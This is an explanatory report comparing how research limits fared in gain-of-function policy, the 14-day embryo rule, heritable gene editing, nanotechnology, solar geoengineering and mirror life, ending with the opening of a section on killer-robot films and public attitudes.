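Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline. Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH and saw no practical reason for the delay. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026. It doesn't mention COVID-19, but it bans federal funding for life-sciences research in "countries of concern". The White House's fact sheet on the 2025 order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), had named China and Iran as examples of such countries.

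The policy also bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project falls under the ban if it is intended to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and could also have serious consequences for society. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban must say so in writing. Their institution then assesses the risks and benefits, and a single government-wide board advises the funding agency on whether the project lies outside the ban.

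It is hard to tell exactly which research the policy prohibits. Its opening section rules out dangerous gain-of-function research "in any circumstance", yet a footnote directs reviewers to weigh its possible contribution to vaccines and treatments. A project's benefits can therefore affect whether it counts as dangerous. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, which were incomplete but easy to check. The new one could apply to any biological agent, as Mondaq's legal commentary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes.

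The penalties are far heavier than any the virologists could have imposed on one another in 2012. A researcher or institution may lose current grants and up to five years of future ones, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such risk. According to Mondaq, false statements could also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, a law for recovering public money from people who obtained it dishonestly. The policy largely leaves out companies that take no federal money, as the 1976 guidelines did. The US government acknowledges that closing this gap will require legislation.

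The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the board existed and the NIH had its own requirements. The deadlines for the board and for guidance to institutions fell in October and November 2026, about eighteen months after the order, so this suspension had already outlasted the voluntary pause.

In 2012 virologists decided for themselves when to stop and restart their experiments, but scientific bodies now argue about the rules from outside. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the biosecurity organisation NTI welcomed some of the safeguards promised in the 2025 order but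 thought the order threatened research that protects Americans.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain set its limit on embryo research before scientists could keep embryos alive long enough to reach it. After the birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. According to *Human embryo research*, an account by the law firm Bristows, the committee weighed the usefulness of research against fears of "unscrupulous scientists" and claims that embryos deserve special protection. In its 1984 report, the committee proposed that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

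At about that age a faint line called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis. After it forms, an embryo can rarely split into identical twins, so some people date the beginning of an individual from it. Warnock wanted a limit that inspectors could check, and did not claim that biology dictated the number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". People could support the same limit for different reasons. An American government ethics board had already proposed 14 days in 1979 because an embryo has by then finished implanting in the womb.

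Fear of embryo research also differed in kind from fear of an epidemic. Many opponents thought the experiments wronged the embryo itself, and safety equipment could not resolve that objection.

Scientists had good reason to want a settlement. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have outlawed embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which held laboratories to a 14-day limit until Parliament acted. Researchers gave up almost nothing by accepting the limit to head off a ban, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for anything like 14 days. In the earlier inequality, c was therefore close to zero, while L was the loss of the whole field.

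In 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow embryo research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the limit law. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, describes the limit as 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Breaking it is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The limit was probably only one reason Parliament changed its mind, since scientists had also campaigned hard and promised progress against inherited disease.

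For most of its history, the 14-day limit restrained nobody. It was "largely theoretical" in 1990, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research*. Hardly anyone questioned it because embryos rarely survived more than a few days, according to BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos*. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, called it a "shining example" of science policy. It may deserve that praise as a political settlement, because it let research proceed in a country where many people objected. But the record from 1984 to 2016 is very weak evidence that scientists can restrain themselves.

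The 14-day limit became a real restraint in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* says laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days for legal rather than technical reasons. Sarah Norcross of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours an extension, says the limit also deters projects that would only approach 14 days. By the end of 2016, British scientists were asking Parliament to extend the limit to 28 days, but no British laboratory is known to have broken the law in the decade since.

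The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions follow, loosened its own rule first. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. In May 2021 the society removed this from its list of prohibited activities and called for public discussion. Specialist reviewers could then consider individual projects where the public broadly supported such work and the law allowed it.

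"Decay" is a poor label for this change because it implies a hazard that experiments can measure, and no experiment can show how much respect an embryo deserves on its fifteenth day. The case for extending the 14-day limit rests on larger benefits, such as a better understanding of miscarriage and inherited disease, but an opponent can accept these benefits and still object to the extension.

Regulators and advisers now support a 28-day limit on embryo research, but legislators still do not. The Dutch Health Council recommended the longer limit in October 2023, BioNews reported. The HFEA made the same recommendation to the British government in 2024, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In a speech published by the HFEA, its chief executive acknowledged critics who think scientists should learn more about the first 14 days before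 asking for more.

On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos solely for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Until then they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were already too old to show what happens just after fertilisation. Critics warned of "designer babies", but the new law forbids anyone to implant the embryos in a womb and leaves reproductive cloning and heritable editing illegal. It also keeps the 14-day limit, although the Dutch Health Council had advised a different number of days.

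The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research since early 2025. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced a summit of more than 100 people, and the final report is expected in the autumn, according to the regulator's July 2026 papers (HFEA, 2026). Earlier research found that the public largely supported an extension, though some worried that it might lead to genetically altered people (BBC Science Focus, *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*).

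### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo so that any resulting child could pass the change on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical in the 2010s. In January 2015 Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised Asilomar, joined a small meeting in Napa, California, whose participants urged scientists not to try it in patients yet. That December an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore, declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus.

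The statement carried no penalties, and influential bodies soon became more permissive. In 2017 the US National Academies said clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions. The Nuffield Council went further in July 2018 and found heritable editing "morally permissible" if it was safe, as described in BioEdge's *UK bioethics thinktank endorses germline modification*.

Four months later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. ČT24's *Čeští vědci prozkoumali možnosti genetické úpravy lidských embryí* reports that his work had unexpected side effects and drew worldwide outrage, comparisons with Nazi experiments and a sharp condemnation from the World Health Organization. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, the outrage matters as much as the breach, because it suggests that most people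 in the field still considered the limit binding. But several American scientists had known of his plans and raised no public alarm, so colleagues' disapproval did little when it could still have prevented the experiment.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Prosecutors used this general medical offence because the 2003 Chinese guidelines that forbade the experiment carried no criminal penalty. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, so He's breach of the norm led to stronger enforcement there.

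In March 2019 Berg joined the geneticist Eric Lander and 16 others in *Nature* to propose a global moratorium on heritable editing. Countries would promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each could then decide for itself, provided that it gave notice and debated the matter publicly. Baltimore did not sign. He had chaired the committee of a second summit, held just after He Jiankui's announcement, which called instead for a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Berg and Baltimore, two of the men most responsible for Asilomar, now disagreed about moratoria. No international agreement followed.

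In May 2025, organisations representing cell and gene therapy renewed the call by asking for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their members develop treatments that alter only the patient's own cells, so they also have a commercial reason to prevent a scandal over edited babies from damaging the whole field's reputation. The timing suggests that the norm had begun to constrain work that someone wanted to do. Later that year a new American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study heritable editing.

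Evidence on safety is also improving. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, described by ČT24, researchers compared how early human embryos repair different kinds of DNA damage. The embryos coped well with a break in one strand but repaired breaks across both strands much less reliably. CRISPR-Cas9, the tool He Jiankui used, cuts both strands, whereas a newer method called base editing cuts only one. The finding supports the caution urged in 2015 about CRISPR-Cas9 and might one day help justify a looser rule for base editing, but the summit also required social consensus, which safety evidence cannot provide.

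### What *Brave New World* and cloning stories contributed

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) opens in a hatchery where technicians grow people in bottles, and its title has become shorthand for the dangers of controlling reproduction. President George W. Bush cited the novel in August 2001, in the televised speech announcing that he would restrict federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells. He said that the country had arrived at Huxley's brave new world, and he mentioned the hatchery. The novel gave him a way to explain the decision, but whether it influenced the decision is much less certain, because he also gave moral reasons that did not depend on it. The restriction also applied to public money, and scientists had not asked for it.

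A cloning story presented as true had a more measurable effect. In *In His Image* (1978), the journalist David Rorvik wrote that a wealthy man had paid to have himself cloned. A congressional subcommittee held a hearing on cloning that May, where scientists testified that nobody could yet clone a human. The hearing led to no law, and a judge later called the book a hoax. Many countries banned reproductive cloning, but only after Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, 65 years after Huxley's novel was published.

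The Warnock report discussed cloning and the growth of a fetus outside the womb as possible future developments. Both resemble the technology in Huxley's *Brave New World*, and a 14-day limit would prevent a hatchery like the one in the novel. But this overlap doesn't establish that the committee took anything from the novel, because scientists were discussing the same possibilities.

As part of the current British review, members of the public listened to nine fictional conversations about three possible futures for the rule. The conversations are available in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*. In one, a father and daughter differ over embryo research and their Christian faith. In another, a woman talks to her aunt, a doctor, about research into repeated miscarriage. Unlike Huxley, the organisers chose stories that give hope as much room as worry.

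### Why some limits were easier to keep

The table compares the American rules on pathogens, the British limit on embryo research and the norm against heritable editing.

| | Pathogen experiments | 14-day limit | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | Depends on expert judgement about what an experiment might produce | Anyone can count the days | Clear: no pregnancy from an edited embryo |
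| Cost of obeying | High for the few laboratories that do the work | Almost nothing until 2016, rising since | Low for most scientists, high for companies set up to do it |
| Legal backing | Conditions on federal money, with little hold on private work | Act of Parliament since 1990 | National laws that vary widely; no treaty covering the world |
| Sanctions | Loss of grants, for up to five years | Up to ten years in prison | Three years in prison for He, under a general medical law |

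These cases don't show that clear limits last longer than vague ones. The British limit was clear, but it also placed little burden on researchers and had criminal law behind it, and any of these could explain why it held before 2016. He Jiankui broke a clear limit. The influenza researchers kept to a voluntary pause that carried no sanctions, although only for a year.

The most informative evidence comes from Britain since 2016, because obeying the limit on embryo research meant giving up more than before, while the limit, the law and the penalty stayed the same. Scientists who now wanted to go past the limit lobbied to change it but obeyed it in the meantime. This suggests that a clear legal limit can hold even when it blocks research scientists want to do, at least for a decade and where every laboratory needs a licence from a regulator. American virologists never had such stable rules.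 Each new accident or dispute reopened the debate over what to forbid, and a change of government could change the rules.

British researchers also have a partial way round their limit. They can use stem cells to build structures that resemble early embryos, and the 1990 Act's time limit doesn't apply to these. A laboratory can therefore study some later stages of development in a model while destroying its real embryos on time. This makes the limit easier to obey than it looks and may partly explain its good record.

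## Case comparisons: nanotechnology, solar geoengineering and mirror life

Influenza researchers paused work on viruses they had already made, whereas in nanotechnology, solar geoengineering and mirror life, people described a catastrophe years or decades before anyone could have caused it. Restraint is easy at that stage because hardly anyone has a product or a career to protect. But nobody can test the danger yet, and the public may focus on a version of the technology that is never developed.

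### Grey goo

Nanotechnology involves making materials and devices with parts roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself and every copy did the same, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth within two days if they did not run out of chemicals first.

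Bacteria double quickly, but they don't consume the world because they run short of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler thought an engineered replicator might be tougher than bacteria and able to consume more kinds of material, so an accident in one laboratory could turn the living world into a mass of replicators. This scenario became known as grey goo.

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. After a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, the institute drafted guidelines stating that artificial replicators should not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making the machines depend on a fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. This safeguard closely resembles the use of weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. But the guidelines were voluntary, and nobody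 could build the machines they covered, so nobody gave up an experiment to comply.

Popular alarm came later. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that scientists should give up some lines of research, including self-replicating nanotechnology. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, a company loses control of a swarm of microscopic robots in the Nevada desert, and the swarm reproduces, learns and hunts people. The novel spread a fear that had begun with Drexler, the technology's best-known advocate, whom Crichton quoted in the book.

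### How chemists disowned the assembler

The main American response was to distinguish nanotechnology from Drexler's machines. The federal government had begun a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, and its backers needed Congress and the public to support it. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms in so small a space and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers and that living cells already build things with molecular machinery.

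Smalley ended his last exchange with Drexler, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, by telling him, "You and people around you have scared our children." That month President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier draft had called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term for his programme. The final version replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", ordinary chemistry in which molecules arrange themselves. The law still listed self-replicating machines among the ethical questions for the National Academies to consider.

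Fear therefore changed the definition of nanotechnology more than it changed laboratory work. Smalley's remark about children shows that he had public opinion in mind, but he also had technical objections, and agencies might have declined to fund assemblers even if nobody had heard of grey goo. The case differs from the self-restraint at Asilomar, where scientists stopped work they wanted to do, because most nanotechnologists had never wanted to build an assembler.

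Drexler revised his warning in 2004. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. Machines fixed inside a small factory and fed on prepared chemicals could do the job, and they would be unable to escape. Someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but Phoenix and Drexler worried more about new weapons and arms races. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He changed his mind because of a better design, but both that design and the one behind his original fear existed only on paper, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

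### What happened to ordinary particles

A less dramatic hazard came from the very fine particles that manufacturers were already putting into sunscreens and other products. Regulators usually treated these particles no differently from larger grains of the same substance. But fine particles have far more surface area per gram than coarse ones, which can make them more reactive, and they can travel deeper into the lungs. In 2002, ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials.

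In April 2003 a British newspaper reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo, although he later denied using the expression. In June the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), dealt with self-replicating machines in an annex. It found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could build them and no interest among mainstream scientists in trying. Its recommendations were mostly about manufactured nanoparticles. It said that regulators should treat them as new chemicals and that nobody should release them to clean up polluted land or water until research had shown this to be safe.

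Britain's experience with nanotechnology counts against critics' claim that vivid fears crowd out likely ones. Shortly after the publicity over grey goo, an official inquiry set that fantasy aside and examined nanoparticles. The inquiry might have happened anyway, given ETC Group's campaign, but the publicity did not prevent it.

Rules took much longer. Britain asked companies to report their nanomaterials voluntarily between 2006 and 2008 and received only about a dozen submissions. A similar American programme drew about 30 companies. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos. The European Union has required labels on cosmetics containing nanomaterials since 2013 and specific safety data on nanoscale forms of chemicals since 2020. Legislators and officials made these rules, which apply to products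 and leave scientists free to study the particles.

### Principles for reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the planet. In one method, aircraft or balloons would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did something similar and lowered global temperatures by about 0.5°C for around two years (Hester and Segall, 2026, *The Case Against Blanket Bans*). In another method, ships would spray sea salt into low clouds to make them whiter.

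Neither method removes carbon dioxide from the air. If a country masked a lot of warming for decades and then stopped, temperatures would rise very fast. Many people also fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Research could weaken those efforts before anyone released a particle, so safe laboratory practice cannot prevent this harm.

The first widely cited norms came from Oxford in December 2009, when five academics proposed what became the Oxford Principles in their *Brief memorandum to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009). Under these principles, regulators should treat geoengineering as a public good. Researchers should consult the people their work affects, publish their plans and all their results, and submit the work's impacts to independent assessment. Nobody should decide on deployment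 until proper governance exists. The five included a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, so the principles were partly rules that scholars in other fields wrote for experimenters.

The committee and the British government endorsed the principles. In March 2010 about 200 scientists met at Asilomar, deliberately imitating the 1975 meeting there. Physics Today's *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (2010) reports that the organisers called research "indispensable" but wanted it done with "humility". According to KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010), their later report made five recommendations, most of them related to transparency. The 2010 meeting produced nothing as specific as the 1975 meeting's containment levels for particular experiments, which a funder adopted the next day.

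*Nature* criticised the Oxford Principles for giving researchers no concrete instructions. The drafters replied in *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) that methods as different as whitening clouds and capturing carbon could not share detailed rules. They pointed to the Belmont principles for medical research, which are just as general yet guide the boards that approve experiments on patients. The comparison is fair, but those boards can refuse permission, and geoengineering had no equivalent.

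Governments went slightly further that October, when parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should not go ahead without an adequate scientific basis. The Wilson Center's *Geoengineering for Decision Makers* calls this a moratorium on experiments, although it exempts small, controlled studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

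### Experiments that scientists and residents stopped

SPICE, a publicly funded British project, was an early test of the Oxford principles. It planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a kilometre-long hose to a tethered balloon. The trial was designed to study the hose and would have had no cooling effect. In 2011 the research council postponed it after a review panel asked for more work on public engagement and on where the research might lead. Matthew Watson, the project's leader, cancelled the trial in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and an earlier patent application by people connected with the project. The application was the kind of private claim on the technology that the first Oxford principle was meant to guard against.

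SPICE is the clearest case here of scientists restraining themselves, because the project's own leader stopped the trial even though nobody had shown that it would hurt anyone. But he was under pressure, since the funder had already delayed the trial and campaigners had attacked it.

Scientists on SCoPEx, a Harvard solar geoengineering project, hoped eventually to release a kilogram or two of chalk-like dust from a balloon in the stratosphere. They planned a flight over northern Sweden in June 2021 only to test the balloon, without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. Nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay, the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

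In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city stopped them, and in June its council voted unanimously against letting them resume, although the city's own consultants had found no measurable health risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* attributes the objection mainly to secrecy, since the researchers had not told the public or local leaders well in advance.

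Residents in both places enforced something close to the second Oxford principle. The researchers lost a site because of their objections, which was a real but local penalty. In 2024, the American Geophysical Union published an ethical framework that again included public participation and transparency, according to Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024).

A major funder adopted the norms in May 2025, when Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate. The money covers 21 projects, up to five of which involve small outdoor experiments. Before an outdoor trial, the agency requires a published environmental assessment and consultation with local people, and an independent committee oversees the programme. Consultation is thus a condition of funding, much as containment was under the NIH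 guidelines. The conditions don't apply to companies that raise their own money, and investors have begun to back such companies.

Researchers disagree about whether to run solar geoengineering experiments at all. Academics launched the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in 2022, asking governments to refuse public money for the technology and ban outdoor tests. Opinion seems to be moving the other way. Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, reports that some mainstream environmental groups now openly call for more research into what most environmentalists once treated as taboo. The taboo is weakening because these groups are more worried about the heat, not because they have learned that the particles are safer.

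### Bans on something that was not happening

The American state bans grew largely from a different belief, that the white trails behind aircraft are "chemtrails" containing toxic chemicals that a government or hidden organisation is spraying on the public. The trails are actually condensation. Hester and Segall report that about 10% of Americans hold this belief and that anti-vaccination groups have coordinated campaigns for state bans.

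Tennessee's General Assembly passed the first ban in 2024. The preamble to its *Senate Bill No. 2691* (2024) says it is "documented" that the federal government or its agents may conduct geoengineering experiments by dispersing chemicals. State Affairs reports that supporters cited a White House report on solar geoengineering as evidence, although the report said there were no plans for a comprehensive research programme. The report was meant to show how the government would oversee research, but it helped to persuade people that the spraying was real.

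Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made geoengineering and weather modification a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. It also ended the state environment department's authority to research weather modification and required public airports to report monthly on aircraft equipped for it, according to the Florida Senate's *Geoengineering and Weather Modification Activities* (2025). The attorney general soon announced that enforcement had begun, FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida cracks down on ‘cloud seeding’ under new weather modification ban* reported. Hester and Segall found no documented violations. In 68 years, the environment department had never received an application to modify the weather.

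Most other attempts to ban solar geoengineering failed. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) lists 37 states, and SRM360's tracker includes bills that would only require disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists says one of the 70 bills from the 2026 session became law, but it still lists only Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana as having bans.

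The Tennessee and Florida laws do not cover the airliner trails that their supporters feared. Tennessee prohibits releasing substances with the "express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight, and Florida uses nearly the same words. Airlines do not create trails for that purpose. The laws do cover outdoor experiments, but make no distinction between releasing a few kilograms of dust and running a programme to cool the planet. Hester and Segall warn that loosely written bills could even apply to a researcher running a climate model. Tennessee's law does not, because it covers only releases into the atmosphere.

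Hester and Segall favor permits over bans, so they have a reason to stress the bans' faults. Their strongest argument is that a state can demand monitoring and reports if it issues permits, but learns nothing if it imposes a ban. Federal law requires operators to report weather modification to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration but does not let the agency forbid it. Government auditors estimated in 2026 that 78% of initial reports contained an error.

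The bans do have one advantage over the scientists' norms in that they bind everyone within the state, including private companies. The Oxford Principles could not stop Make Sunsets, an American start-up, from releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons without public consent, but a state ban could.

| | Scientists' norms | Local objection | State bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Oxford Principles | Alameda, northern Sweden | Tennessee, Florida, Louisiana |
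| Main complaint | Research without accountability | Nobody asked us | Secret spraying |
| What it can stop | Work by researchers who accept the norm or need a funder that does | One experiment at one site | Any deliberate release in the state |
| Penalty | Loss of reputation or of a grant | Loss of the site | In Florida, prison and fines |

None of the three can prevent the largest danger, a country deciding to cool the planet on its own. Particles released in the stratosphere over another continent would still dim the sun in Florida. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for a strategic edge, while governance lags.

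### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has created one, and existing life could not evolve into one because all those molecules would have to reverse at once.

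In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in which 38 scientists warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They were concerned that a mirror bacterium might go largely unnoticed by the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species, and the group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

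The signers included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome pioneers Craig Venter and George Church, immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists. Some had hoped for years to create mirror organisms. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, that wanted to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Scientists from both universities signed. Most of the 38 signers say they at first doubted that the danger was serious.

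Adamala and colleagues asked for more than Berg and his fellow signers did in 1974, when they sought a pause until a conference could weigh the risks. Adamala's group wants a prohibition with no planned end, to be lifted only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. It wants funders to announce that they will not pay for the work, and governments to consider laws. It also wants to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, so that research halts well before anyone can make the organism itself.

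The group recommends no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules, or on most work to build ordinary cells from scratch. Mirror molecules on their own cannot reproduce, and some may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

### Objections, replies and official responses

The most common objection is that the danger is too remote to regulate. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports that Szostak himself thinks mirror life is probably some way off, and that estimates range from 10 to 50 years. The signers treat the delay as a reason to act now, before large investments give people something to lose. The history of embryo research gives them some support, since Britain agreed its 14-day limit when it hindered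 almost no research, and the limit still held once it began to restrict what scientists could do.

Critics also doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough to eat, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. Food supply was also a weakness of the grey goo scenario. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on these alone. They concede that a mirror bacterium might be worse at feeding, but think freedom from predators could make up for it. The claim about nutrients rests on experiments with ordinary bacteria. Whether freedom from predators would outweigh poorer feeding in a real soil or gut is a guess, as the group more or less admits when it calls its analysis "necessarily uncertain".

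The scientists who warn against creating mirror life also oppose making a strain designed to die outside the laboratory, a safeguard recommended at Asilomar, because laboratories have accidents and organisms evolve. Even if the strain never escaped, it would show others that mirror life can be made, and a later team could leave out the safeguards.

Researchers who make mirror molecules worry that rules against mirror organisms will spread to their own work. The signers' exemption only partly addresses this worry, because they also suggest that authorities consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components, which a chemist developing a mirror drug would also buy. Monitoring is milder than a ban, but it would still add a burden to research the group says it wants to leave alone.

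A subtler problem is that evidence for relaxing the norm is hard to get, because the decisive experiment would require making the forbidden organism. In 1975, too, only banned experiments could have settled some questions. Mirror-life researchers are in a slightly better position because they can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules without making anything alive. Strong responses would weaken a central part of the argument for the norm.

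Official bodies have mostly responded to the warning about mirror life with studies and recommendations. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the science and how it might be governed. The workshop is not wholly independent support for the warning, because the National Academies held it at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which the signers organise their own meetings.

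Binding rules are harder to find. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* urges the United States to work with China in particular. It argues that secrecy is infeasible and that an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Several of the 38 signers work in China, which may make cooperation easier.

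The signers do not believe that anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. That is good news, but it is little evidence of the norm's strength. Some researchers did give up a long-held ambition, which is more than nanotechnologists did over assemblers, but nobody has yet had to stop when close to making the organism.

### Which fear was best aimed?

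Specialists proposed the most accurately targeted limits. The mirror-life proposal specifies the organism, the steps that lead to it and the related research that should continue. The chemtrails story led to state bans that do not address contrails and do not distinguish between a harmless test and a planetary programme. No one has identified a research rule that resulted from the novel *Prey*. The rules on nanoparticles came from toxicology and from an inquiry that had set aside the novel's machines.

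The mirror-life warning is based on molecules that researchers can already make and test, and it came from people across the relevant fields, some of whom had wanted to build the organism. Drexler was a specialist too, and the Foresight guidelines were just as precise, but they concerned a machine that most chemists thought impossible. Expertise alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. If the immune-system argument fails, however, the mirror-life warning will look more like the grey goo warning than its signers expect.

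So far, the best-targeted limit, on mirror life, rests mainly on reputation and the difficulty of the work. The worst-targeted limits, on geoengineering, are state laws, and breaking Florida's can mean prison. Legislators in Tennessee and Florida had voters who were already angry, whereas the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life have a technical report of about 300 pages and very little public alarm. A louder campaign might win them a law, but without the exemptions. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, have begun to work out how to describe the danger to the public. Journalists are already using their own images. Cara (2026), for example, opens *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* with the mirror universes of science fiction.

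## Surveys and experiments: whether fiction and news change public attitudes

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on whether films about killer robots turn Americans against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Activists who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and news reports about them often use pictures from the *Terminator* films. Opponents of a ban accuse the activists of using fiction to frighten people. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered how the debate would differ if James Cameron had never made those films.

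### Killer robots in films and in questionnaires

In Good Authority, a political science website, Young and Carpenter describe asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and television series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half the sample answered this question before the ones about weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and the other half afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

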